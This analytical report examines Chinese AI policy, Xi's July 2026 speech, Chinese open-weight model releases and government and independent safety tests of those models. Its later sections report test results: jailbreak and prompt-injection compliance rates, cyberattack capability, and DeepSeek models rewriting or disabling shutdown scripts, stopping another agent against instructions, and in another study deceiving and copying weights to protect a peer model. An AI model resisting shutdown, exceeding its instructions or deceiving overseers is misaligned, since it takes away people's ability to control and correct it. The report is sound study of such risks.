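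In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guide for developers and regulators that has no legal force. The risks it covers include loss of control and the danger that AI could help extremists acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework also says that open-source models can spread problems, since a flaw in a shared base model can pass into products built on it, but it does not propose to stop the publication of such models.

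The framework contains most of an argument for keeping some models' weights private: a model could teach someone to make a pathogen, and published models spread beyond anyone's control. It does not draw that conclusion. Current models may not have seemed dangerous enough, or it may have seemed that developers could manage the problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A decision with such large economic consequences may also have seemed to belong to somebody more senior.

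In the 2026 five-year plan, the government promised to manage AI's risks throughout its life cycle and to strengthen security assessments. Xi warned about losing control at another Politburo study session in January 2026, but the subject was future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS. The speech that covered both open source and loss of control came six months later.

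### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi had never before attended the World AI Conference in person. Arcesati notes that his fullest remarks on AI had come in closed study sessions, so outsiders had seen only summaries. This time the government published the full text of his remarks, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), in Chinese and English.

He offered four observations about what all countries should do. The first was mainly about economic growth, including upgrading old industries and planning new ones. In it, he said countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He did not mention weights, models, DeepSeek or any other company, and "open source and openness" was the stock phrase from 2017. But he was almost certainly including open weights, since Chinese open models were a main topic of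 the conference and Moonshot, a Beijing developer, announced its Kimi K3 model at the same time.

Xi's second observation was that countries should be more aware of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable". He distinguished risks inherent in the technology from those that follow from its use. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, nearly the same list as in April 2025. He also said AI must always remain under human control. In the same paragraph he objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, presumably referring to American restrictions. Other countries could raise the same objection if Beijing ever restricts a model itself, though Beijing could reply that the restriction protects them too.

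Xi then asked for respect for different civilisations and a larger role for the United Nations. Later in the speech he promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These concrete promises did not include access to future Chinese models. The speech would have been an obvious place to commit China to publishing its best weights if Xi had wanted to.

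Near the end, Xi returned to risk. In the official English version, governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence is stronger. It means that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve those measures. Read literally, this is a commitment to increase precautions as models become more capable. According to Arcesati, it is also the first time Xi is known to have spoken of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically.

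Many people read the speech as an endorsement of open models. Quartz (2026) reported that Xi had presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI, and Zheng (2026) wrote in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that Beijing was using "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its vision of global governance. Webster says some went further and concluded that Xi had strengthened his commitment to open-weight releases regardless of the risks.

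There is some reason to treat Xi's reference to open source as significant. Observers had been speculating that Chinese companies would soon stop publishing their best models, because training was so expensive and the models were becoming more dangerous. Xi chose to mention open source near the start of a speech to a world audience, at a time when American officials were worrying about Chinese open models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, concluded that China was not ready to abandon open source, despite its safety concerns. Her reason was that cheap open models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology while the United States had little comparable to offer.

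Webster rejects the claim that Xi doubled down without regard to safety. He reads the first two observations together, as a version of Xi's 2014 remark that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI contain a similar formula. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one phrase can cover a rogue AI, a cyberattack and political dissent. Webster argues that leaders know development and security can conflict, and insist on having both. In his view, they have embraced open models but have not yet decided how to balance them against control.

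Webster's reading fits the text better. People who think Xi doubled down rely on half a sentence and discount several sentences about control. Schaefer's view is closer to Webster's than it first appears, because she expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Still, Xi's formula gives equal weight to two aims, so officials can't use it to choose between them when they conflict. Xi never said that openness itself might be a source of risk, or that some models should stay closed. He could therefore cite his speech to justify either approving or forbidding the release of a dangerous model.

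It is also unclear what Xi means by control. Arcesati notes that in Chinese AI policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" sounds more like an AI system behaving in ways that nobody intended, and Xi's mention of inherent risks supports that reading. But Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about misaligned AI as safety researchers abroad understand it. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's top theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Drawing on Matt Sheehan's work, Webster argues that Xi's idea of control may cover more than preventing an AI from going rogue but surely includes that. This seems right, since a leader who worries about unrest and leaks would very likely also worry about a system that nobody can shut down.

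Lu wondered whether any action would follow the new attention to safety, and whether that attention was strategic or opportunistic, since Chinese leaders want credit abroad for sharing other countries' concerns. The essay in the Party journal suggests that the Party also discusses human control of AI internally, but the essay is not a government decision.

### What these texts bind anyone to do

None of the plans, reports and speeches described here contains a promise that Chinese companies will publish the weights of future frontier models. The closest is the request about models in the "AI+" opinions, which sets no capability level, deadline or penalty and names no company. In the 2021 plan, the government asked companies to share code and designs. In the 2026 work report, it promised to support open-source communities, and Xi asked countries to encourage open source. A company could keep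 its best model private without breaching any of these texts. Chorzempa says the 2026 five-year plan doesn't prevent a developer such as Alibaba from becoming more closed.

The lack of a promise to publish is partly a matter of genre. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes five-year plans as high-level guidance that leaves Beijing flexible about how to reach its goals. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, calls the latest one "long on aspirations and short on specifics". The warnings are just as vague, and no official in these texts names a test result or capability that would stop a release. The lack of a promise therefore does not amount to a plan for restraint.

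Loose guidance can still change what companies do. Charles Sun of Yale argued in the same DigiChina collection that the state influences companies through subsidies, procurement and the consequences of misreading its direction, so they act without waiting for a formal order. He regards DeepSeek's open releases as a commercial bet that happens to suit the state. Managers who have seen "open source" in the work report and heard it from Xi have one more reason to publish their models. An official who wanted to stop a release would have to explain why that model should be an exception to a practice Xi has encouraged.

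Such an exception would not be unusual in China. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points to a method called "trigger-based regulation" in the new five-year plan. Under this method, regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete danger appears. Officials promoted and tolerated internet companies for years before starting an abrupt crackdown in 2020, and Zhang says regulators have been similarly tolerant of generative AI.

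Waiting for harm before regulating is badly suited to open weights, though. Regulators could order an internet company to change its lending or prices after they saw the harm, but they can't recall weights that have been published. They would have to act before publication, perhaps prompted by an accident with a more advanced American model.

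## What Chinese companies released, and why

Officials have had many chances to stop a release. More than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing powerful models by December 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and the models have grown larger since. In almost every month of 2026 up to August, the largest open Chinese model was bigger than any open American one, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises figures from Hugging Face.

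### The main releases since R1

The 2025 details in the table below come from Meinhardt and colleagues, and most of the July and August 2026 details come from DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026). Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the Intelligence Index, which combines scores on nine tests of economically useful tasks.

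| Released | Model and developer | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | 671 billion weights; MIT License; about level with OpenAI's o1 |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3, Alibaba | Eight models of 0.6 to 235 billion weights; Apache 2.0, another permissive licence; the largest scored slightly above the best American open model on Arena that December |
| 11 July 2025 | Kimi K2, Moonshot | 1 trillion weights; MIT License, modified so that very large commercial users must credit Moonshot; also above the best American open model that December |
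| 28 July 2025 | GLM-4.5, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Up to 355 billion weights; MIT License; third-highest Arena score of any open model that December |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, Alibaba | Up to 397 billion weights; the 35-billion version had one of the fastest starts of any open model |
| Late April 2026 | V4, DeepSeek | DeepSeek's next-generation model, released around the same time as updates to Qwen, Kimi and Tencent's Hunyuan |
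| 2 July 2026 | Hy3, Tencent | 299 billion weights; designed to work as an agent |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion weights; Moonshot seeks a share of revenue from companies that host it; the largest and best open model at the time, with 60 on the Intelligence Index |
| Early August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | 2.4 trillion weights; custom licence with conditions for large businesses; 58 on the index, fifth among all models and second among open ones |
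| Early August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, Alibaba | 27 billion weights; Apache 2.0; 52 on the index, and small enough for a consumer's computer |
| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 60 on the index, level with Kimi K3 |

The date for V4 comes from CGTN and the entry for Hy3 from Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026). Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse an attack on its own systems. In the first week of August, MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, said that it too would open-source another model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, Global Times).

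The licences have loosened and then tightened. In 2024 Alibaba allowed only research use of the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5 covered by its restrictive licence, and DeepSeek put limits on V3. In 2025 both companies switched to licences that allowed almost anyone to use the models for almost any purpose. The two largest models of 2026, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, came with commercial conditions again. This pattern fits companies that first wanted users and now want revenue. The new conditions could help Moonshot and Alibaba collect money from large, law-abiding businesses, but they would not prevent deliberate misuse of the weights.

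### How far the models have spread

Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and publish their methods. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

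People also make derivatives of these models by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting them. Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and nearly all of that 70% came from Qwen. By August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with about 200 more added each day, according to a passage of its summer report that Constellation Research quoted.

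Other counts also put China ahead of the United States, but they disagree about its share. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) gave Chinese models 41% of downloads over the past year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported 44% for popular new models in 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues cited 17.1% for August 2024 to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. These counts cover different periods and different models, and none of them measures China's overall share of AI use.

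Company and state figures need more caution. CGTN reported more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models without saying who had counted them. Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads for Qwen, along with 300,000 derivatives. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, described the 3 billion as a six-month total. But *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, explains that the figure is cumulative and covers every platform, including China's ModelScope. Qwen also leads by Hugging Face's own count, with about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

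Download counts don't show how many people use a model, though. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, and automated software tests may fetch the same model repeatedly. A company can also download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer millions of questions. Lambert and Brand found that other measures of use follow the same trend as downloads, which makes the overall picture somewhat more credible. None of these measures shows what people use the models for.

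Total downloads are also weak evidence about frontier models. Models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire. If Beijing stopped companies from publishing their largest models but allowed the rest, almost all of this downloading could continue.

That 1% understates how much people depend on the large models, because most users reach them through a hosting company. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of the text processed by leading open models in June 2025, even though Qwen had far more downloads. Chinese models' share of that traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These percentages exclude closed models and cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Developers also use large models to make smaller ones through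 distillation, so a ban on the largest would eventually affect people who never use them directly.

Foreign companies adopted R1 quickly. Microsoft, Google and Amazon offered it on their cloud services, and the American company Perplexity published a version with the political censorship removed, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices because they feared for their data. Companies could avoid that risk by running the weights themselves. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. The AI Wire reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters now build on Chinese ones.

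### How much the state caused

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were releasing models before China's leaders honoured any of them for it. DeepSeek released its first model in November 2023, more than a year before Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng to Zhongnanhai. Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise as a base for other models to Qwen2.5. Z.ai released GLM-4 in June 2024. Officials had endorsed open source in general since 2017 but had not yet singled out these companies as examples.

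Other developers moved towards open release after R1, including MiniMax. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eightfold or ninefold. R1's commercial success and the leadership's attention to DeepSeek came within weeks of each other, so the timing can't show which persuaded these companies. Meinhardt and colleagues emphasise competition, arguing that once good models were free, it became harder to charge for a closed one that was no better.

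The state did help indirectly. It trained many of the engineers and helped build computing centres, and some local governments now fund projects that work with open-source communities. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University and has state investors, so it is less independent of the state than DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support for open models has been substantial but not the sole cause of their success. That seems right. The state made it easier to build good models in China, and its praise probably made publication more attractive, but several companies had chosen to publish before the praise.

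### The companies' own reasons

Liang explained his reasons for openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, six months before R1. He said that keeping a disruptive technology secret gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team's accumulated knowledge. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one, said it earned a company respect and helped attract people, and said DeepSeek would not go closed. He took this position before he received his honours, so they can't have prompted it. But DeepSeek also had fairly little to lose financially from openness, because it had a hedge fund behind it and no large cloud business to protect.

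Researchers at other developers have a similar motive, since publishing a model earns them credibility abroad. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed start-ups how an open release could help attract investors as well as staff.

A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights. A developer needs the same scarce chips to train its next model and to serve customers of the current one. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve many of those customers. In July 2026, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscriptions because demand had strained its chip supply, according to AI News (2026). American export controls have therefore probably encouraged open releases unintentionally.

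Companies also hope that free models will help them sell other products. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, told an online forum that it was better to enlarge the whole market, "creating a much larger market for our premium enterprise services". Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, can sell computing power and business software to people who started with a free Qwen model. These plans may not work, because anyone may host a model released under the MIT License and keep all the revenue. Meinhardt and colleagues were uncertain whether the companies' strategies were viable in the long term.

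Finally, open models put pressure on American companies' prices. Qwen3.8-Max costs about $6 per million text fragments of output, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. The real saving is often smaller, because Qwen writes more text to complete a task. Customers still have a good reason to switch, since Qwen cost $1.13 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $2.03 for Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored about the same. The Chinese government may welcome this pressure, but a Chinese company trying to win customers would undercut American prices anyway.

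Most of these reasons are stronger for a company that is behind. James Wang, an American technology investor, told ChinaFile that Chinese developers might start closing their models if they thought they had a significant lead.

### Alibaba's closed models and its reversal

Alibaba's recent decisions help test whether companies publish their best models because the state wants them to. The company had kept its "Max" models closed since starting the line in January 2025, while publishing smaller Qwen models. In 2026 it offered the strongest version of Qwen3.6 only through its API. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported that Qwen3.7-Max was also closed. Alibaba did this despite the support for open source in the "AI+" opinions and the 2026 work report, and there is no sign that officials punished it.

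Webster thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation. Unlike the start-ups, Alibaba has enough data centres to serve many customers, and it can sell them other services too. It also needed the money. In the first quarter of 2026 its operations and investments used 17.3 billion yuan more cash than they brought in, compared with a surplus of 3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Xiao Meng (2026), a columnist on Sina Tech. Alibaba attributed the change partly to spending on cloud infrastructure, fast deliveries and winning users for its Qwen app. Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, left in March, and outsiders wondered whether the company would abandon open source. Crystal Liu reported on the company's own news site that an Alibaba executive expected AI products to become the cloud unit's largest source of revenue within about a year.

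Moonshot and Z.ai were competing for the lead among open models without Alibaba. In July, Alibaba showed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference, where Xi had called on countries to encourage open source. It put the model on its API at the start of August and published the weights about a week later, its first open-weight release of a Max model.

The downloadable version of Alibaba's model handles only text, while the hosted one also accepts images, video and longer documents. Businesses that sell access to the model or a coding assistant built on it need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period, a condition that eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* also describes. Webster reports that Alibaba, like Moonshot before it, was seeking a share of what other companies earn by hosting the model. According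 to Yicai Global, Alibaba gave up some potential API profit to gain influence over the software that people will use to build AI agents.

Alibaba's decision to keep its earlier models closed is better evidence of commercial motive than its decision to open Qwen3.8-Max. It kept them closed while the government was encouraging openness, so it evidently did not regard that encouragement as an order. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max within weeks of Xi's speech and may have done so partly to please him. But competition from Moonshot and Z.ai is enough to explain the reversal, and the restrictions in the licence suggest that Alibaba wanted to be paid.

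Beijing may not need to ban a release if the developer can earn more by keeping the model closed. A large cloud company like Alibaba would probably give up less by agreeing to an informal request to keep a model closed than a start-up with too few chips would. But a company that keeps a model closed for money may open it if a competitor opens its own, even if the model has become more capable. Alibaba's Max models went from closed to open in this way while their scores were rising.

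### Who wants the releases to continue

Each release gives more people a reason to want another. Chinese cloud companies can charge customers to run models that somebody else paid to train. Some Chinese developers now design their open models to work on domestic chips, so chip makers benefit from new releases too. Hospitals, factories and software companies that have adapted one model may expect a better version next year. Abroad, hosting companies profit from these models, and start-ups use them to avoid paying American prices.

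If Beijing stopped the next release, these groups would still have the models they already use. A hospital could keep a model that works, and many would be content to, given that thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022. The companies that compete to offer the newest model have more to lose. Hugging Face found that developers' interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so a host with nothing new could quickly lose customers. These companies are far fewer than the people who download Qwen, but they have more money at stake and better access to officials.

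There is little public evidence that Chinese companies have lobbied Beijing to keep open-weight releases legal. The closest example is Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute, who has argued publicly for light rules. Alibaba and other developers could also have objected in private when the Commerce Ministry talked with them about limits. Chinese companies seldom lobby in the open, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to how hard they are pressing. Foreign users have less influence. They could complain that China had promised to share its technology, but most could keep using older Chinese models or switch to open models from Meta, Nvidia or OpenAI.

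## What tests of the released models found

Companies that profit from Chinese releases would find them harder to defend if one of the models had proved dangerous. Most public tests come from two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Two Chinese groups, Concordia AI and Fangcun AI, have also tested DeepSeek's models.

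These testers have interests of their own, so a finding is more believable when testers with opposed interests share it. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models. When CAISI published its results on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to say that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. American companies may win customers if Chinese models look backward or unsafe. DeepSeek commissioned the test reported in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and a tester that hopes for more such work has a reason to be lenient. Concordia states that DeepSeek had no say in the design or the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. Fangcun took no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows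 safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

### The gap with the best closed models

Testers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model that performs about as well as the open one and count the time between the two release dates.

In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber, where it solved over 20% more tasks. When Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking that November, CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model up to then.

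By the time CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it was combining scores from five fields into one number. It borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the record of successes and failures. On its scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

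In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public, which developers had little chance to train on. On CAISI's private software engineering test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public mathematics tests, they scored within three points of each other, but only because both got nearly full marks.

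CAISI used the same method for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to estimate the overall gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Mozilla estimated four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

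UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested cyber skills with 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones requiring ten years' experience. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each task and also ran the models ten times through a long simulated attack on a company network. The newest estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which places Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

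| Tester | Chinese model | Field | Closed model at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on the long attack | 4 to 7 months |
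| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber figures show no clear trend. UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Barry's figure is at the upper end of UK AISI's new range, but it comes from a different index, so it doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

The difference in ability that a six-month gap represents can also vary over time. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. UK AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would make the same jump.

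### Cyberattack

The American and British institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

One test was the simulated network attack that UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the steps itself. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven.

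The other test was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, in which a model writes attack code for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, they reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

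Kimi K3 can sometimes break into a small, badly defended company network by itself, if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. A real company would usually be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way to complete the attack. But the testers ran only a few of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they called the results preliminary.

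Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused to develop attack code in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test refusals. Security professionals also develop attack code to find and fix flaws, so a model that refuses requests based on their wording will help attackers too. The American models in this comparison had their normal safeguards switched on.

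Earlier DeepSeek models had been much easier to misuse. In CAISI's 2025 tests, the updated R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, wording designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the updated R1 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in the material they were processing. Publicly known attacks of this kind never succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI reported that result even though it was favourable to a Chinese model, which is some reason to trust its unfavourable results.

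Concordia AI similarly found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, a later version of V4 Pro, could help people find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. This help makes attacks easier for less skilled people.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 with a warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay could give defenders some time to prepare, but anyone who downloaded the weights afterwards could remove the controls.

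Price also affects how dangerous a model is. One run of the long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4 Pro got less far on average, but a criminal who attacks many companies may need only a few attacks to succeed.

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, so it depends on which of those an attacker can use. Anyone who could get round the safeguards on the best American models already had better help than Kimi K3 could give. But people who relied on open models gained from both releases, because GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 were the most capable open models for cyberattack when they came out. The tests suggest that the releases added some risk of ordinary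 cybercrime. They do not indicate that either model could disable a power grid or a banking system, and neither test simulated such a target.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A model could contribute to a biological attack by explaining things that people would otherwise need years of training to learn. The public evidence on Chinese models mostly concerns whether they answer sensitive questions and how much knowledge of biology they contain. It doesn't show whether anyone could use them to make a biological weapon.

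CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2. The model answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but far more than American models did, and in greater detail. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, so some answers may have been wrong. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety organisation SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the tasks it was given. Both testers found weaker refusals than in the best American models, though they used different tasks.

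Concordia AI tested knowledge more directly and found that V4 Pro 0813 scored above human baselines on some biology benchmarks. It concluded that the model might make tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences easier for people who lack the knowledge. Although legitimate researchers need help with the same tasks, Concordia listed biology and cyberattack as its two main misuse concerns.

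According to UK AISI, leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. If Chinese models trail the leading models by several months, they have probably begun to reach that level too.

None of these results comes from a trial comparing people who attempt laboratory work with and without a Chinese open model. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and researchers would have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. Written tests don't measure how hard it is to get materials and equipment or to do delicate work by hand. A model that does very well on them can still be little use to a novice in a laboratory, but it can also remove the one obstacle holding back a trained person.

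The evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner. Concordia assessed chemistry separately and found that V4 Pro 0813 knew a great deal, but was not the best in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds when compared with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own predecessor. This only ranks the models against each other, and even the lowest-ranked could know enough to be dangerous.

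### Large-scale manipulation

The worry here is that someone could use a model to mislead or pressure large numbers of people, for example before an election. With a published model, no provider can notice that thousands of messages come from one customer.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was worse than its predecessor at covertly manipulating people, because its attempts were easier to spot. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor, though less often than other models. Once the weights are public, a user could retrain the model to attempt such persuasion. Its lack of skill at covert manipulation would probably be harder to change, so that is the better protection.

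A broader analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk in recent frontier models. These tests measure how a model behaves in a conversation, but not whether a large campaign would succeed. Such a campaign also needs accounts, an audience and a way to avoid removal by the platforms, and it may fail even if every message is well written.

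In 2025 CAISI, an American agency with a particular interest in publicising such findings, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This political bias may matter to someone who asks a chatbot about Taiwan, but it is different from skill at persuading people. The argument that open Chinese models add to the danger of mass manipulation therefore rests mainly on general reasoning.

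### Loss of control

Testers check whether a model tries to escape human control and whether it could succeed, and they got different answers to these two questions for DeepSeek's models.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 on tasks in which the model could change the script an operator would use to shut it down. The model rewrote the script to avoid being stopped in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 40% rate is the better guide to how a downloaded copy might behave.

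Fangcun AI found something very similar in another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, in October 2026, after running 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another task, the model stopped a second AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. Fangcun's researchers thought the model could still put finishing a task ahead of caution.

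The fall from 39% to 2% is encouraging because anyone running a downloaded model can include the same instruction. The instruction doesn't help if the operator forgets to include it or wants a model that resists being stopped. A more capable model might also need stronger protection than a sentence in its instructions.

American models have behaved in similar ways. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to complete a task that would cause another AI model to be shut down. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven acted to protect the other model, and that the researchers observed models using deception, disabling shutdown controls and copying weights. The problem is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Chinese training methods.

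These percentages are less precise than they look because, as both Concordia and Fangcun found, the DeepSeek models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. This may make a model behave better than usual, or it may lead the model to treat the scene as a puzzle and do something it would not do to a real operator. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 40% by an unknown amount.

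Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. A model that rewrites a shutdown script but can do little else is a minor problem, because its operator can still cut the power. The same behavior would matter far more in a model that could move to another computer. In May 2026 Concordia's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety with respect to loss of control was stagnating.

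### Whether safeguards survive release

In Concordia's tests, jailbreaks adapted to V4 Pro 0813 lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the field. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. These gains give a rough indication of the protection lost when the model runs without a provider's guardrails.

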